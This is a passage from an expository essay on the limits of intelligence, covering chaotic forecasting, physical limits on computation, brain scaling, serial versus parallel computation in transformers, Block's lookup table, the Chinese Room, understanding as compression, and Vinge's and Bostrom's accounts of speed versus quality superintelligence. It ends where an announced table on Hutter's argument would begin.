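Even with the right theory and unlimited computing power, a forecaster has to know the starting conditions. In a chaotic system, small errors in that knowledge grow exponentially. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives the weather as an example. After about ten days, predictions from large atmospheric simulations are worse than a guess based on the local historical climate.

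Suppose that errors double every day, that today's temperatures are accurate to 0.01 of a degree, and that a forecast becomes useless once it is 10 degrees out. The error then has room to grow a thousandfold. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, so the forecast lasts about ten days. In general,

days of useful forecast = log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ initial error).

If better instruments cut the initial error a thousandfold, to 0.00001 of a degree, the forecast lasts about 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement extends it to 30. Each extra day requires one more bit of precision in every measurement. A forecast a year ahead would require an initial error no larger than about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ of a degree, which thermal noise and quantum effects make impossible. More computing power can reduce the errors from approximate calculation, but it cannot make the initial measurements more precise.

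The limit applies to details more than to averages. Nobody can say today whether it will rain in London on a given afternoon next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson point out that the statistics of simple chaotic systems remain predictable, and a superintelligence could be better than people at finding such patterns. In more complicated systems, even the statistics can change unpredictably. They think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably unpredictable for this reason, since single neurons can behave chaotically. It is still an open question whether the brain as a whole amplifies small differences into different decisions.

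Controlling a chaotic system is easier than forecasting it, because someone who can act on the system can measure it again every day and correct the error while it is still small. If errors double daily whatever she does, Touchette and Lloyd's minimum is one bit a day, or 365 bits over a year, which is also the extra precision the year-long forecast requires. An ordinary instrument can easily deliver one bit a day, but no instrument can deliver 365 extra bits in a single reading, as the forecast would need.

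## How far can more processing power go?

Ashby's processing limit still needs its own argument, which comes from physics. Every thinker is a physical object, so its mass, size and energy supply limit how much it can compute.

### What physics allows

The ceiling that Bremermann conjectured in 1962 depends only on mass. Multiplying a kilogram by the square of the speed of light gives its energy, and dividing that by Planck's constant gives about 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second. Critics objected that Bremermann had misread the relation between energy and time in quantum theory, as Lloyd reports in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). Seth Lloyd, who also co-wrote the control theorem described earlier, relied on a later result. A system with average energy E needs at least

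πħ/2E seconds

to change into a distinguishably different state, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The entire energy of a kilogram therefore allows at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, four times Bremermann's figure.

Lloyd also calculated that such a computer could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits if it filled one litre, but it would have to turn all its matter into radiation at nearly 600 million kelvin. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would take about as much power as the Sun puts out. The *Bekenstein bound*, a more general limit on the information in any region of space, is far looser. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, gives it as 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits per kilogram of mass per metre of radius, or about 10⁴² bits for Lloyd's litre.

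*Landauer's principle* sets a minimum on the heat released by erasing one bit. The minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, and it falls in proportion to the temperature. This limit applies only to erasure. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can in principle do any calculation without erasing anything, though it must still erase bits to correct its errors.

Present machines are far below most of these ceilings. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026) estimate in *Photons = Tokens* that a language model uses about 1.8 joules and on the order of 10¹² arithmetic operations to produce one token, a piece of text a few characters long. A one-kilowatt machine therefore manages about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Lloyd thought that a kilogram of ordinary matter, with one bit on each atomic nucleus, might reach 10⁴⁰. Even if each arithmetic operation counts as 10,000 of Lloyd's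 simpler ones, his figure is more than 10²¹ times higher. Computers that doubled in speed every two years would need about 140 years to reach it.

Landauer's limit is much closer. Litowitz and colleagues estimate that today's logic gates use between a thousand and a million times the minimum energy for each switch, so their efficiency could double only ten to twenty times before reaching the limit. Their headline figure is a gap of about 5 × 10¹⁹ for each token, but it compares the energy of the whole calculation with the minimum for erasing about 12 bits, so much of the gap comes from the number of operations rather than from inefficient gates. The electricity supply will probably limit computing before physics does. In the highest projection they cite, AI uses 326 terawatt-hours in the United States in 2028, about 7% of the country's generation, compared with between 53 and 76 terawatt-hours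 in 2024.

In a mailing-list post titled *Limiting factor to the Intelligence Singularity?*, Resch (2023) argues that Lloyd's figures also bound intelligence, since intelligence depends on computation and memory. That seems right, but the bound is high enough to allow machines far more intelligent than any human. Yampolskiy (2017) makes this point in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replying to the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who had listed physical limits among his reasons to doubt that AI would improve without end. Yampolskiy writes that such limits exist but may be too far off to matter in practice.

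Physical limits on computing do matter for blind search. Suppose a computer with the mass of the Earth runs at Lloyd's limit for a billion years and tests one combination with every operation. It could try every setting of a lock with about 305 on-off switches. Adding five more switches would take it about another 20 billion years. A quantum computer could search about twice as many switches, since it needs only about the square root of the usual number of tests. Ashby's thousand-part problem is equivalent to 6,644 switches, so no physically possible machine could solve it by trying every combination.

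### Larger thinkers take longer to consult themselves

Lloyd's limit applies to the total number of operations per second, however the computer divides them up. Spreading the same energy over a thousand times as many gates makes each gate run a thousand times slower. Size also causes delays, because nothing travels faster than light. In the one-litre computer, a bit could flip ten billion times while a signal crosses from one side to the other. Compressing the computer shortens this delay but leaves less room for memory. At the extreme, a one-kilogram black hole would perform just as many operations per second but hold only 4 × 10¹⁶ bits.

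Brains face the same trade-off at much lower speeds. In *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain* (1995), Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick treated the brain as 10¹⁵ memory elements, one for each synapse, the junction where one nerve cell signals to another. They assumed that a signal takes 2 milliseconds to cross a synapse and travels between synapses at 10 metres per second. With more connections, a signal crosses fewer synapses to get from one element to another, but the extra wiring takes up space and pushes the elements further apart.

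| Connections per element | Synapses on the path | Width of the brain | Time spent at synapses | Time spent in transit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 1.25 cm | 100 ms | 1 ms |
| 10,000 | 4 | 10 cm | about 10 ms | 10 ms |
| All the others | 1 | 100 m | 2 ms | 10 s |

The middle row resembles a human brain, and it is the fastest of the three because the two delays are about equal. A bigger brain could use thicker nerve fibres, which carry signals faster. Cochrane and colleagues calculate that quadrupling the brain's volume in this way would double the signal speed but also make the brain 1.6 times as wide, for a net gain of about 25%. The extra blood vessels would cut that to about 15%. They conclude that the human brain is within 10 to 20% of the best that nerve cells can do.

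Even the 25% may be generous. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011), by Douglas Fox, reports that doubling the width of a nerve fibre doubles its energy use but adds only about 40% to its speed. By that rule, signals would take over 10% longer to cross a brain with four times the volume, although extra width speeds up insulated fibres more than bare ones. Shrinking the fibres doesn't help much either. The protein valves that produce nerve signals sometimes open by accident, and a thin fibre has too few of them for the errors to average out. Fibres become too noisy to use below about 150 to 200 nanometres, and the thinnest ones in the brain are already close to that.

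Some brains have evolved ways round these constraints. In most mammals, nerve cells get larger as the brain grows, but in primates they stay small and closely packed. A rodent with as many nerve cells as a human would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms, according to Scientific American. The Cambridge neuroscientist Simon Laughlin, whose team calculated the noise limit, expects diminishing returns from further growth but doubts there is a hard limit.

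The claim that people are near the maximum also depends on an odd definition of intelligence. Cochrane and colleagues measure it by how much memory a system can reach in a given time and how much data it takes in, deliberately leaving out whether it uses clever methods. Their ideal brain compares each new signal with everything it remembers. A chess master doesn't need to do that, and neither does someone using a good library catalogue. The paper gives good reasons why a brain cannot easily become much faster, but two brains of equal speed could still differ greatly in what they do with that speed.

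Machines escape most of this because their signals can travel at close to the speed of light, some 30 million times as fast as those in the table. A computer 3,000 kilometres wide could therefore send a signal across itself in the same 10 milliseconds as a brain. Sandberg estimates that a human-like mind running at normal speed could spread over 30,000 kilometres before delays slowed it down, since the brain as a whole takes a few hundred milliseconds to act. To compare different systems he uses the ratio

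S = length ÷ (signal speed × time for one step),

which is roughly the number of steps a part can take while it waits to hear from another. For the human brain, S is about 1.

One of his imagined machines, Zeus, is a ball of diamond-like material 9,000 kilometres in radius with nearly twice the mass of the Earth. Each node takes a trillionth of a second per step and is a third of a millimetre across, which keeps S at 1 within the node. For Zeus as a whole, S is about 40 billion. If one step felt like a thousandth of a second, a message from a distant node would seem to take about 15 months to arrive. The wiring also fills almost the whole interior, even though Sandberg gives each node only about one long-distance link, and this leaves a shell of processors 1,350 metres thick.

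Heat also limits size, because a ball's volume grows faster than the surface that cools it. In a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg considers a solid ball of circuits that gives off 100 watts per cubic centimetre and cools only by radiation. Even if it could work at 3,600 kelvin, where he expects molecular matter to melt, its radius could not exceed 29 centimetres. Circuits that produced only as much heat as brain tissue could fill a ball 2 kilometres in radius. Pumped coolant allows larger machines, but its pipes take up room and lengthen signal delays. A planet-sized computer with all its parts in step could manage only about 25 steps per second. Sandberg suggests dividing it into small, fast parts that rarely communicate. Large brains are arranged similarly, with dense local wiring and few long connections.

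### Why a thousand processors may give a speed-up of only 20

Many jobs include some steps that cannot run side by side. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 how severely this limits parallel machines. If s is the share of the job that must run serially and N is the number of processors, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/N).

Suppose a job takes one processor 100 hours and 5% of it is serial, meaning it can't be split among processors. A thousand processors cut the other 95 hours to under six minutes, but the 5 serial hours remain, so the job runs 19.6 times faster. A hundred processors would make it 16.8 times faster, and no number of processors could make it more than 20 times faster.

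Amdahl's law is simple arithmetic and holds for any job of fixed size. But in 1988 another computer scientist, John Gustafson, replied that people often use a bigger machine to do a bigger job. If the serial part still takes 5 hours, a thousand processors can do a thousand times as much parallel work in the next 95 hours as one processor could, so a team could analyse a thousand genomes instead of one.

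Faster steps would shorten the serial part, but speed can increase much less than Lloyd's totals suggest. A nerve cell fires at most about a hundred times a second, while a chip takes about a billion steps a second, which makes it ten million times as fast. Sandberg puts the limit for molecular matter at about 10¹⁵ steps a second, because faster switching would take more energy than chemical bonds can withstand. That leaves perhaps another factor of a million, compared with more than 10²¹ for total operations. Future machines will probably increase the number of steps they take at once much more than the speed of each step, and how useful that is depends on the problems they have to solve.

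### Problems that seem to need one step after another

Some problems that look serial can be solved in parallel. Half a million processors can add up a million numbers in 20 rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on until one total remains. The task looks serial because people usually picture adding one number at a time, which takes about a million steps that each need the previous total.

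Nobody knows a similar trick for tracing a signal through an electronic circuit. Each gate's output depends on the gates before it, so if a million gates form a chain, the obvious method takes a million steps. Computer scientists call this the circuit value problem, and it is *P-complete*. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be turned into it quickly. A fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would therefore give a fast parallel method for every problem in P. Most experts believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

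A machine could use brute force to avoid working out a chain of results one after another. It would give each possible set of intermediate results its own processor and check them all at once. With 300 unknown yes-or-no results, it would need 2³⁰⁰ processors, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that much of what people want from AI belongs with the hard cases. They hypothesize that progress in reasoning, decision-making and modelling physical systems requires more serial steps, not just more parallel computation. One of their examples is rule 110, which is similar to the row-updating rules that Finzi and colleagues gave to language models. Predicting a cell many updates ahead under rule 110 is P-complete. Another example is the motion of many colliding objects. An arrangement of billiard balls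 can imitate any computer, so predicting where the balls will end up is, in general, as hard to speed up as running a program. Stephen Wolfram calls processes that allow no shortcut computationally irreducible.

These examples differ in strength. The P-completeness of rule 110 is a theorem. Liu and colleagues also prove that in some specially built decision problems, even a nearly optimal choice requires serial work. But both results limit parallel machines only if the unproved belief about P is true. The case for mathematical questions is weaker. Liu and colleagues observe that a school word problem can be drawn as a network of sums, which resembles the circuit value problem. But P-completeness describes how the hardest cases behave as they grow, and an ordinary word problem has only a few steps. They also accept that a parallel method may solve most cases that arise in practice, or get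 close enough to the answer.

With memory, a system can also do serial work ahead of time. Suppose a camera turns away from a billiard table for a minute. A system that didn't track the balls during that minute has to work through every collision to compute their current positions, while one that kept updating their positions needs only the next step. Ashby's quick mathematician may likewise have done most of her steps years before, so a quick answer is poor evidence that little serial work went into it.

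### What a language model can compute in one pass

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers and then produces one token. Each layer processes the whole text in parallel. A longer text adds work within each layer but doesn't add layers, so the number of serial steps stays the same.

Between 2022 and 2024, several groups turned this observation into theorems, which Liu and colleagues summarise. The groups proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve in one pass only problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve. The conclusion that one pass cannot solve P-complete problems also depends on an unproved belief, that fixed-depth circuits of reasonable size cannot solve everything in P. The 2025 paper assumes this belief is true when it calls such models "provably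 incapable" of solving serial problems in general. The theorems also concern problems of growing size, and they don't specify the length at which a particular model will fail.

Writing out its reasoning lets a model carry out more sequential steps than a single pass allows, because each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next pass. It can trace a chain of a thousand gates in about a thousand passes by writing down one gate's output at a time. Theorems from 2024, by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal and by Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, show that transformers that reason this way can solve problems that fixed-depth circuits cannot, if the usual beliefs about those circuits are correct. The theorems establish that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it.

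A long series of steps doesn't always add serial depth. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, start from random noise and clean it up over many rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that if each round uses a fixed-depth network, the model cannot solve any problem that fixed-depth circuits cannot, even with unlimited rounds. The rounds approach a definite target, so a fixed number of them gets close enough and the rest only refine the result. This fits earlier experiments, in which image quality stopped improving after about 300 rounds and a diffusion language model did about as well with 32 rounds as with 1,024. The theorem assumes a well-trained network and an answer whose complexity does not grow with the problem.

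Experiments by other groups provide the evidence that serial steps help in practice. On four sets of mathematics problems, models that wrote one long chain of reasoning scored higher than models that used the same number of tokens on several short chains and took a majority vote. On a test of graduate-level science, the gains from voting levelled off, while longer reasoning kept helping. In a simulated task of controlling a humanoid body, a network with eight narrow layers outperformed one with four layers, each sixteen times as wide, although the wide network had roughly a hundred times as many connections.

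These results fit the hypothesis, but they don't show that the tasks are inherently serial. A longer chain also gives a model room to notice a mistake and start again. Majority voting is also a weak baseline, because it discards a correct answer that appears only once. Repeated sampling makes better use of parallel attempts because it keeps such an answer if there is a way to recognise it.

### Does limited output cause a sudden collapse?

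Another limit might come from how much a model can write. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA*, studied questions that require several facts in a row, such as the birth date of the lead actor in a film by a certain director. By a "single pass" they mean one complete reply, including any reasoning in it, and not one trip through the layers. They start from Fano's inequality, a theorem that relates the chance of error to the uncertainty that remains. If all the possible answers are about equally likely, their result is

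accuracy ≤ (C + 1)/β,

up to a maximum of 1. Here β is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, once the model has the question and the source text, and C is the entropy of the model's reply, which caps the information the reply can carry. With C at 200 bits, the bound allows perfect accuracy until β passes 201. At 400 bits it allows about 50%. The paper calls this drop an "accuracy cliff".

The inequality is a theorem, but applying it to long questions requires an assumption. Wan and colleagues suppose, without deriving it from the inequality, that β grows in proportion to the length of the text and is multiplied by a constant factor with every additional fact. But if the text settles the answer, as it should in a fair reading test, someone with unlimited computing power has no uncertainty left, so β is zero and the bound permits a perfect score. Each added fact increases the work of finding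 the answer, which Shannon's measure leaves out. A version based on the usable information of Xu and colleagues might capture this work, but it would be a different theorem.

The experiments tested two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on questions that needed between one and four facts, which were hidden among similar but irrelevant ones. Accuracy reportedly followed the predicted curves. The experiments also tested a method that asks for one fact at a time, inserts each finding into the question and discards the reasoning that led to it. This consistently did better than answering in a single reply. The method adds serial steps but also keeps each prompt short, so the improvement could come from either.

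According to the same paper, faster hardware does not stop errors from compounding in serial reasoning. If each step depends on the one before and is right 99% of the time, a chain of 100 steps is right only about 37% of the time. At 99.99% per step, the figure rises to 99%. A mind that reasons in long chains therefore needs very reliable steps or a way to catch its mistakes before it builds on them.

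## Is processing information the same as understanding it?

A student can check every line of a long calculation, find no mistakes and still not see why the answer came out as it did. She has processed all the information in the calculation, but most people would say she hasn't understood it.

### What understanding adds to knowledge

Knowledge can be easy to get and can come in isolated pieces, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Anyone can learn that it is raining by looking outside, without knowing why it rains or when it will stop. Understanding usually takes more work, and what people understand tends to have many connected parts.

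Suppose a passenger has memorised all ten thousand departures in a railway timetable, while a controller remembers only a few hundred. When a train breaks down at a junction, the controller can say which other trains will run late and what would happen if she held the express for five minutes. She understands the railway better than the passenger does, even though she has less information.

Philosophers describe this difference in several ways. Jonathan Kvanvig holds that understanding requires a grasp of the explanatory and other connections within a body of information. Stephen Grimm emphasises how parts of a thing depend on each other, so someone who understands it can tell how a change in one part would alter another. Henk de Regt holds that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can see roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. Catherine Elgin adds that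 understanding can rest on useful falsehoods. For example, physicists understand real gases partly through the model of an ideal gas, whose molecules take up no room.

All four make understanding at least partly an ability, and abilities come in degrees. *Explicating objectual understanding* (2019) equates grasping a theory with being able to use it, and counts how well the theory fits the facts towards understanding too. Wilkenfeld (2017), in *Muddy understanding*, likewise treats accuracy and ability as separate measures of understanding. An ancient astronomer who put the Earth at the centre could predict eclipses well and still be wrong about which bodies orbit which.

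### A machine that looks up every reply

The American philosopher Ned Block argued that no number of questions could conclusively test for understanding, though if understanding is an ability, asking enough questions ought to reveal it. He was arguing against the idea that anything able to reply sensibly to whatever a judge types is intelligent. That idea is drawn from Turing's 1950 test, in which the judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person or machine and tries to tell which it is.

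Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined programmers who list every hour-long typed conversation in which one party talks sense, perhaps replying as his Aunt Bertha would. A machine stores the list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. It would answer any question as well as Aunt Bertha, yet Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking.

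Nobody could build such a table. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³¹, possible texts of 1,000 characters (about 200 words). The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store about 10¹³⁵¹ entries. The table could leave out the machine's replies, since the judge's messages determine them, but if the judge types half the text, that still leaves about 10⁷¹⁶ entries. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, assumed an hour-long test with 50 exchanges and about 10³⁶⁷ possible messages at each turn. He put the total at 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, though his figures multiply out to about 10¹⁸³⁵⁰.

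Block accepted that the table might be physically impossible, but he was attacking a claim about what "intelligence" means, so his counterexample only had to be conceivable. He also gave an example that anyone could try. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, with White on one board and Black on the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so anyone who watches only one board sees brilliant chess.

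The example is a problem for Ashby, who judged chess players by the moves they select. Ashby could reply that the information behind Jones's moves came from the grandmasters, so Jones doesn't break the bound. That is correct, but we can only learn it by looking at how the moves were produced, which was Block's point. Measuring throughput doesn't help either, because Aunt Bertha and the machine receive the same messages and send the same replies. They differ in how they produce those replies, since the machine uses an absurd amount of memory and computes almost nothing.

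### Why the size of the machine matters

The American computer scientist Scott Aaronson drew a different lesson from the table. Because the table is finite, computability theory does not rule out a machine that converses like a person. Anyone who thinks such a machine is impossible therefore has to argue that it would need too much time, memory or program text. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) also discusses earlier writers' argument about size. A human brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses. If a program of roughly that size could hold any conversation, it would be too small to be looking up its replies. The most likely explanation for how it covers so many cases is that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason.

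Aaronson calls this "extremely interesting" but does not endorse it, because it would make efficiency the reason a program is conscious. The argument is more convincing if compactness is treated as evidence of understanding. A table of every sum of two 20-digit numbers would need about 10⁴⁰ entries, while a child needs only 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. Any small device that always adds correctly must therefore use a general method. A pocket calculator also does this, but few people would say it understands arithmetic. Compactness rules out mere memorisation, but how much understanding it indicates depends on how varied the questions are.

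Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, tried to turn the argument into a test. He proposed to count a system as intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything without needing storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. A judge can't see how much the system stores, but can rule out a table of stored replies because one for even a short conversation would not fit in the universe. Luck is also easy to exclude. By Shieber's calculation, a system that can answer fewer than half of all possible questions has less than a 1 in 10²⁷ chance of getting over three-quarters of 1,000 randomly chosen questions right.

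Shieber admits that Block's machine is conceivable. He claims only to have answered Block, not to have shown that passing the test is enough for intelligence. His calculation also assumes that the judge picks questions at random from all possible questions. Real judges favour familiar questions, and a system could store good answers to many of those.

Block had anticipated the objection about size. He argued that if an intelligent system must avoid exponential growth altogether, people may not qualify, because human minds may only delay it long enough to get through life. If delaying it is enough, a trimmed version of his table might qualify too. McDermott answers that nobody has proposed a way to trim the table significantly without solving the hard problems of AI research, and that a table trimmed that way would no longer be just a table.

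McDermott even doubts that the full table is stupid. Suppose a program models Aunt Bertha's mind accurately. It can pass through only a finite number of states in an hour, so an automatic procedure could produce Block's table by listing each state with the reply it leads to. McDermott argues that if the original program could think, rewriting it mechanically should not remove that ability. He suspects that people dismiss the table because they look only at the small program that searches it. But the procedure has to work out the model's response to every possible conversation before the judge types a word. It seems more natural to say that the thinking took place then and that the table is a record of it.

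### The Chinese Room

Block objected only to machines with trivial inner workings, but the American philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that no program, however sophisticated, is enough for understanding. He imagined himself in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, he follows the rules to match one set of shapes with another, and he hands back replies as good as a native speaker's, though he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since he does everything a computer would do, Searle concluded that a computer wouldn't understand Chinese by running the program either.

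The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of the system. A single nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain doesn't understand Chinese, but the speaker does. Similarly, Searle, the rules and the notes might understand it together. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and work outside the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would contain two systems, and that the English-speaking one would have no access to what the Chinese-speaking one understands.

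The scale of the computation makes it hard to trust intuition about the room. A post from the Foresight Institute puts the room's slowdown, compared with a computer running the same program, at "probably a quadrillion-to-one". At that rate, a reply that takes the computer one second would take the man about 32 million years. People who picture someone leafing through a phrase book are picturing something much closer to Block's table than to a man running that program.

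The reply defeats Searle's inference, because a part can lack what the whole has, but it does not show that the whole understands anything. If understanding is only an ability, a room that could really handle any question in Chinese would understand Chinese. If understanding also requires consciousness, the thought experiment does not settle whether the room understands.

### A formula in place of a table

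The argument from size suggests that understanding means replacing a long list with something shorter. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin has long defended this idea. He compares a scientific theory to a computer program that prints the observations, and says the theory explains them only if the program is shorter than they are.

Suppose a student records how far a ball has fallen, without air resistance, after every tenth of a second up to ten seconds. That gives 100 distances of up to 490.5 metres. To the nearest ten centimetres, each takes about 12.3 bits, or some 1,230 bits in all. The formula

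d = 4.905t²

has nine signs, which take about 51 bits at the 50 possible signs that Ashby used. If some readings are ten centimetres too high or too low, listing the corrections takes at most another 160 bits or so. The formula and corrections together are about a sixth as long as the table. *Grünwald 2004 (part 2)*, a set of course notes, recommends choosing the hypothesis with the smallest such total, much as Finzi and colleagues did when they measured learnable structure. The formula also supplies distances that the student never measured, and it shows that a ball falls four times as far in twice the time.

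The Soviet psychologist Aleksandr Luria studied Solomon Shereshevsky, a Moscow newspaper reporter, for almost thirty years from the 1920s and found no clear limit to his memory. Shereshevsky could repeat long lists of numbers or nonsense syllables years after hearing them. Luria once showed him rows of digits that began 1 2 3 4, then 2 3 4 5, then 3 4 5 6. Shereshevsky memorized them with his usual mental pictures and didn't notice the pattern. Luria also reported that he had trouble following stories, because each word called up a vivid image that distracted him from the meaning. He was only one man, and the images may have hindered him more than the size of his memory did. But he took in and kept far more information than most people, and that didn't make him understand it. Block remarks that someone with such a memory could hold a brilliant philosophical conversation if brilliant philosophers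 had written his lines.

The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld has worked out the idea in most detail. In *Understanding as Compression* (2019), he holds that a person understands something if she has a compact representation of it from which she can generate the information she needs. This builds on his earlier paper, *Understanding as representation manipulability* (2013), which described understanding as the ability to manipulate a mental representation. A later paper, *Compressing Graphs*, combines compression with Grimm's emphasis on structure and treats what a person understands as a compressible network.

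The main objection is that a person can have a short code without understanding it. Compressing a computer file makes it shorter but unreadable. The shortest possible version would look like random digits, since any visible pattern could be used to shorten it further. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes a similar point from José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, that Kolmogorov complexity measures how much information there is but not how hard it is to understand.

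A description must also be quick enough to use. A beginner who has memorised the single page of chess rules still plays badly because she can't work out the best move from them in time. Block's table gives answers quickly but is impossibly large. A strong player's knowledge is much longer than the rules but much shorter than any table, and she can apply it in minutes.

Wilkenfeld's account can accommodate this, because it requires the person to be able to use the representation. But that ability then matters as much to understanding as the compression does. A clerk can put times into the formula for falling objects without knowing how far an object would fall on the Moon. To work that out, she has to know that 4.905 is half the acceleration due to gravity on Earth, and therefore that the distance depends on gravity.

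### Proofs too long to take in

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a common border match. If some maps needed a fifth colour, one of them would be the smallest. Appel and Haken showed that this map would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then checked each arrangement and confirmed that a map containing it needs a fifth colour only if some smaller map does too. The smallest map that needs a fifth colour therefore cannot exist.

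The computer needed more than a thousand hours to check the cases in the first proof of the four color theorem. In the 1990s another team reduced the number of arrangements to check to 633, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier verified the whole argument with a proof-checking program. Few theorems now have better evidence of correctness, but no person can hold all the cases in mind. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians who accepted the theorem were relying on something like an experiment, because they could not check the whole proof themselves. Proofs by recent AI systems raise the same issue.

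Mathematicians do understand the strategy of the proof, and can explain why it would work if all the cases come out right. But they can't explain why all the cases do come out right, except by saying that the computer checked them. Yampolskiy describes a similar gap in AI. Anyone could in principle rewrite a neural network as an enormous list of "if" statements, but the result would be "human-readable not human-understandable".

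Nobody has shown that the four-colour theorem lacks a short proof. For data in general, though, counting shows that short descriptions are rare. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten digits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten digits.

Yampolskiy draws on this result to argue that advanced AI systems will make some decisions that nobody can explain both accurately and comprehensibly. His example is a lender's network that uses a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that mentions only the two most important facts is easy to follow, but it leaves out the other 98, which also contributed and might have changed the outcome.

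This sets a very high standard, since most good explanations leave things out. Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, notes that physicists can predict how a gas will expand without tracking each particle. In Li's view, understanding means discarding detail while keeping what matters for prediction and cause. The two-fact explanation of a loan is therefore good if the other 98 facts rarely make a difference, but misleading if they often do.

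Some facts allow no such saving. Chaitin defined a number, Omega, as the probability that a program written by tossing a coin for each digit will eventually stop. Its binary digits are definite, but he proved that a set of axioms n bits long can determine at most n of them, plus a fixed number. To determine many more, a mathematician has to add about as much information to her axioms as the new digits contain. A person could memorise such digits, as Shereshevsky memorised nonsense syllables, but even a genius could not find a shorter explanation for them.

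## Is a smarter mind different in kind from a faster one?

When a short explanation exists, one person may find it while another with the same data doesn't. The second person may only need more time. But if no amount of time would be enough, a faster mind wouldn't help them, and the two minds seem to differ in kind.

### A dog with a thousand years to think

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the American mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that runs at high speed. He imagined a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could spend three years planning an escape while about a minute and a half passed for the captors. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out.

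"Strong superhumanity" would require more than thinking faster. Vinge found it hard to say what it would be like, so he compared it with the gap between dogs and people. He asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight if a dog's mind ran at very high speed. At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would pass in under nine hours.

Vinge left open whether speeding up a dog's mind would give it human insight, but a simple argument suggests it would not. A program run faster gives the same answers sooner. Likewise, a fast dog with the same memory as an ordinary one, given the same inputs in the same order, would have the same thoughts sooner. If a dog would never work out what causes the tides, however long it lived, it would not work it out at high speed either. Extra speed changes the result only when time is limited.

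Vinge thought a human mind would eventually need to grow, because after a few thousand years at the same capacity it would look more like "a repeating tape loop" than a person. A deterministic machine with n bits of memory and no new input must eventually repeat itself, because it has only 2ⁿ possible states. But a brain has so many possible states that this argument gives no reason to expect a loop within a few thousand years. Vinge's figure is a guess about how long a person could keep having new ideas.

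### Bostrom's case for a third form of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a human can do, but faster. The outside world would seem very slow to it, so it might do better with a tiny body or in a virtual world. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is best at tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, even if it is no faster than they are at everything else.

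Bostrom compared existing minds to support the idea that intelligence can differ in quality as well as speed. Other animals lack complex language and are poor at long-term planning and abstract reasoning. He argued that slowness doesn't explain this, since elephant and whale brains probably have more raw computing power than human brains. Cooperation doesn't fully explain it either, because small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have most of the distinctively human abilities. He also mentioned people who can't recognise a simple tune but think normally in most other ways. A mind can lack one talent without being slow, so there may be other talents that every human lacks.

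The example of the tune is the most convincing, because it compares minds that run at about the same speed. The hunter-gatherers are a weaker case, since even an isolated band inherits its language and tools from many earlier generations. None of the examples shows that talents exist beyond the human range. *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important* includes a discussion question about what such talents might be, by analogy with the human talent for interpreting visual scenes. One possibility is the ability to take in a table of a million figures as easily as people take in a face.

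Bostrom also argued that each of the three forms could eventually build the others, so all three could indirectly achieve the same things. A fast human-like mind might spend thousands of years of its own time designing a better mind. Vinge's dog could not do this, so speed can substitute for quality only in a mind that can already design a better one.

### What happens when only part of the world speeds up

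In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter examined how speed affects a mind by asking what else speeds up with it. Suppose a researcher receives one laboratory result a day and thinks about it for eight hours. The table shows what would happen if parts of her world ran ten times faster.

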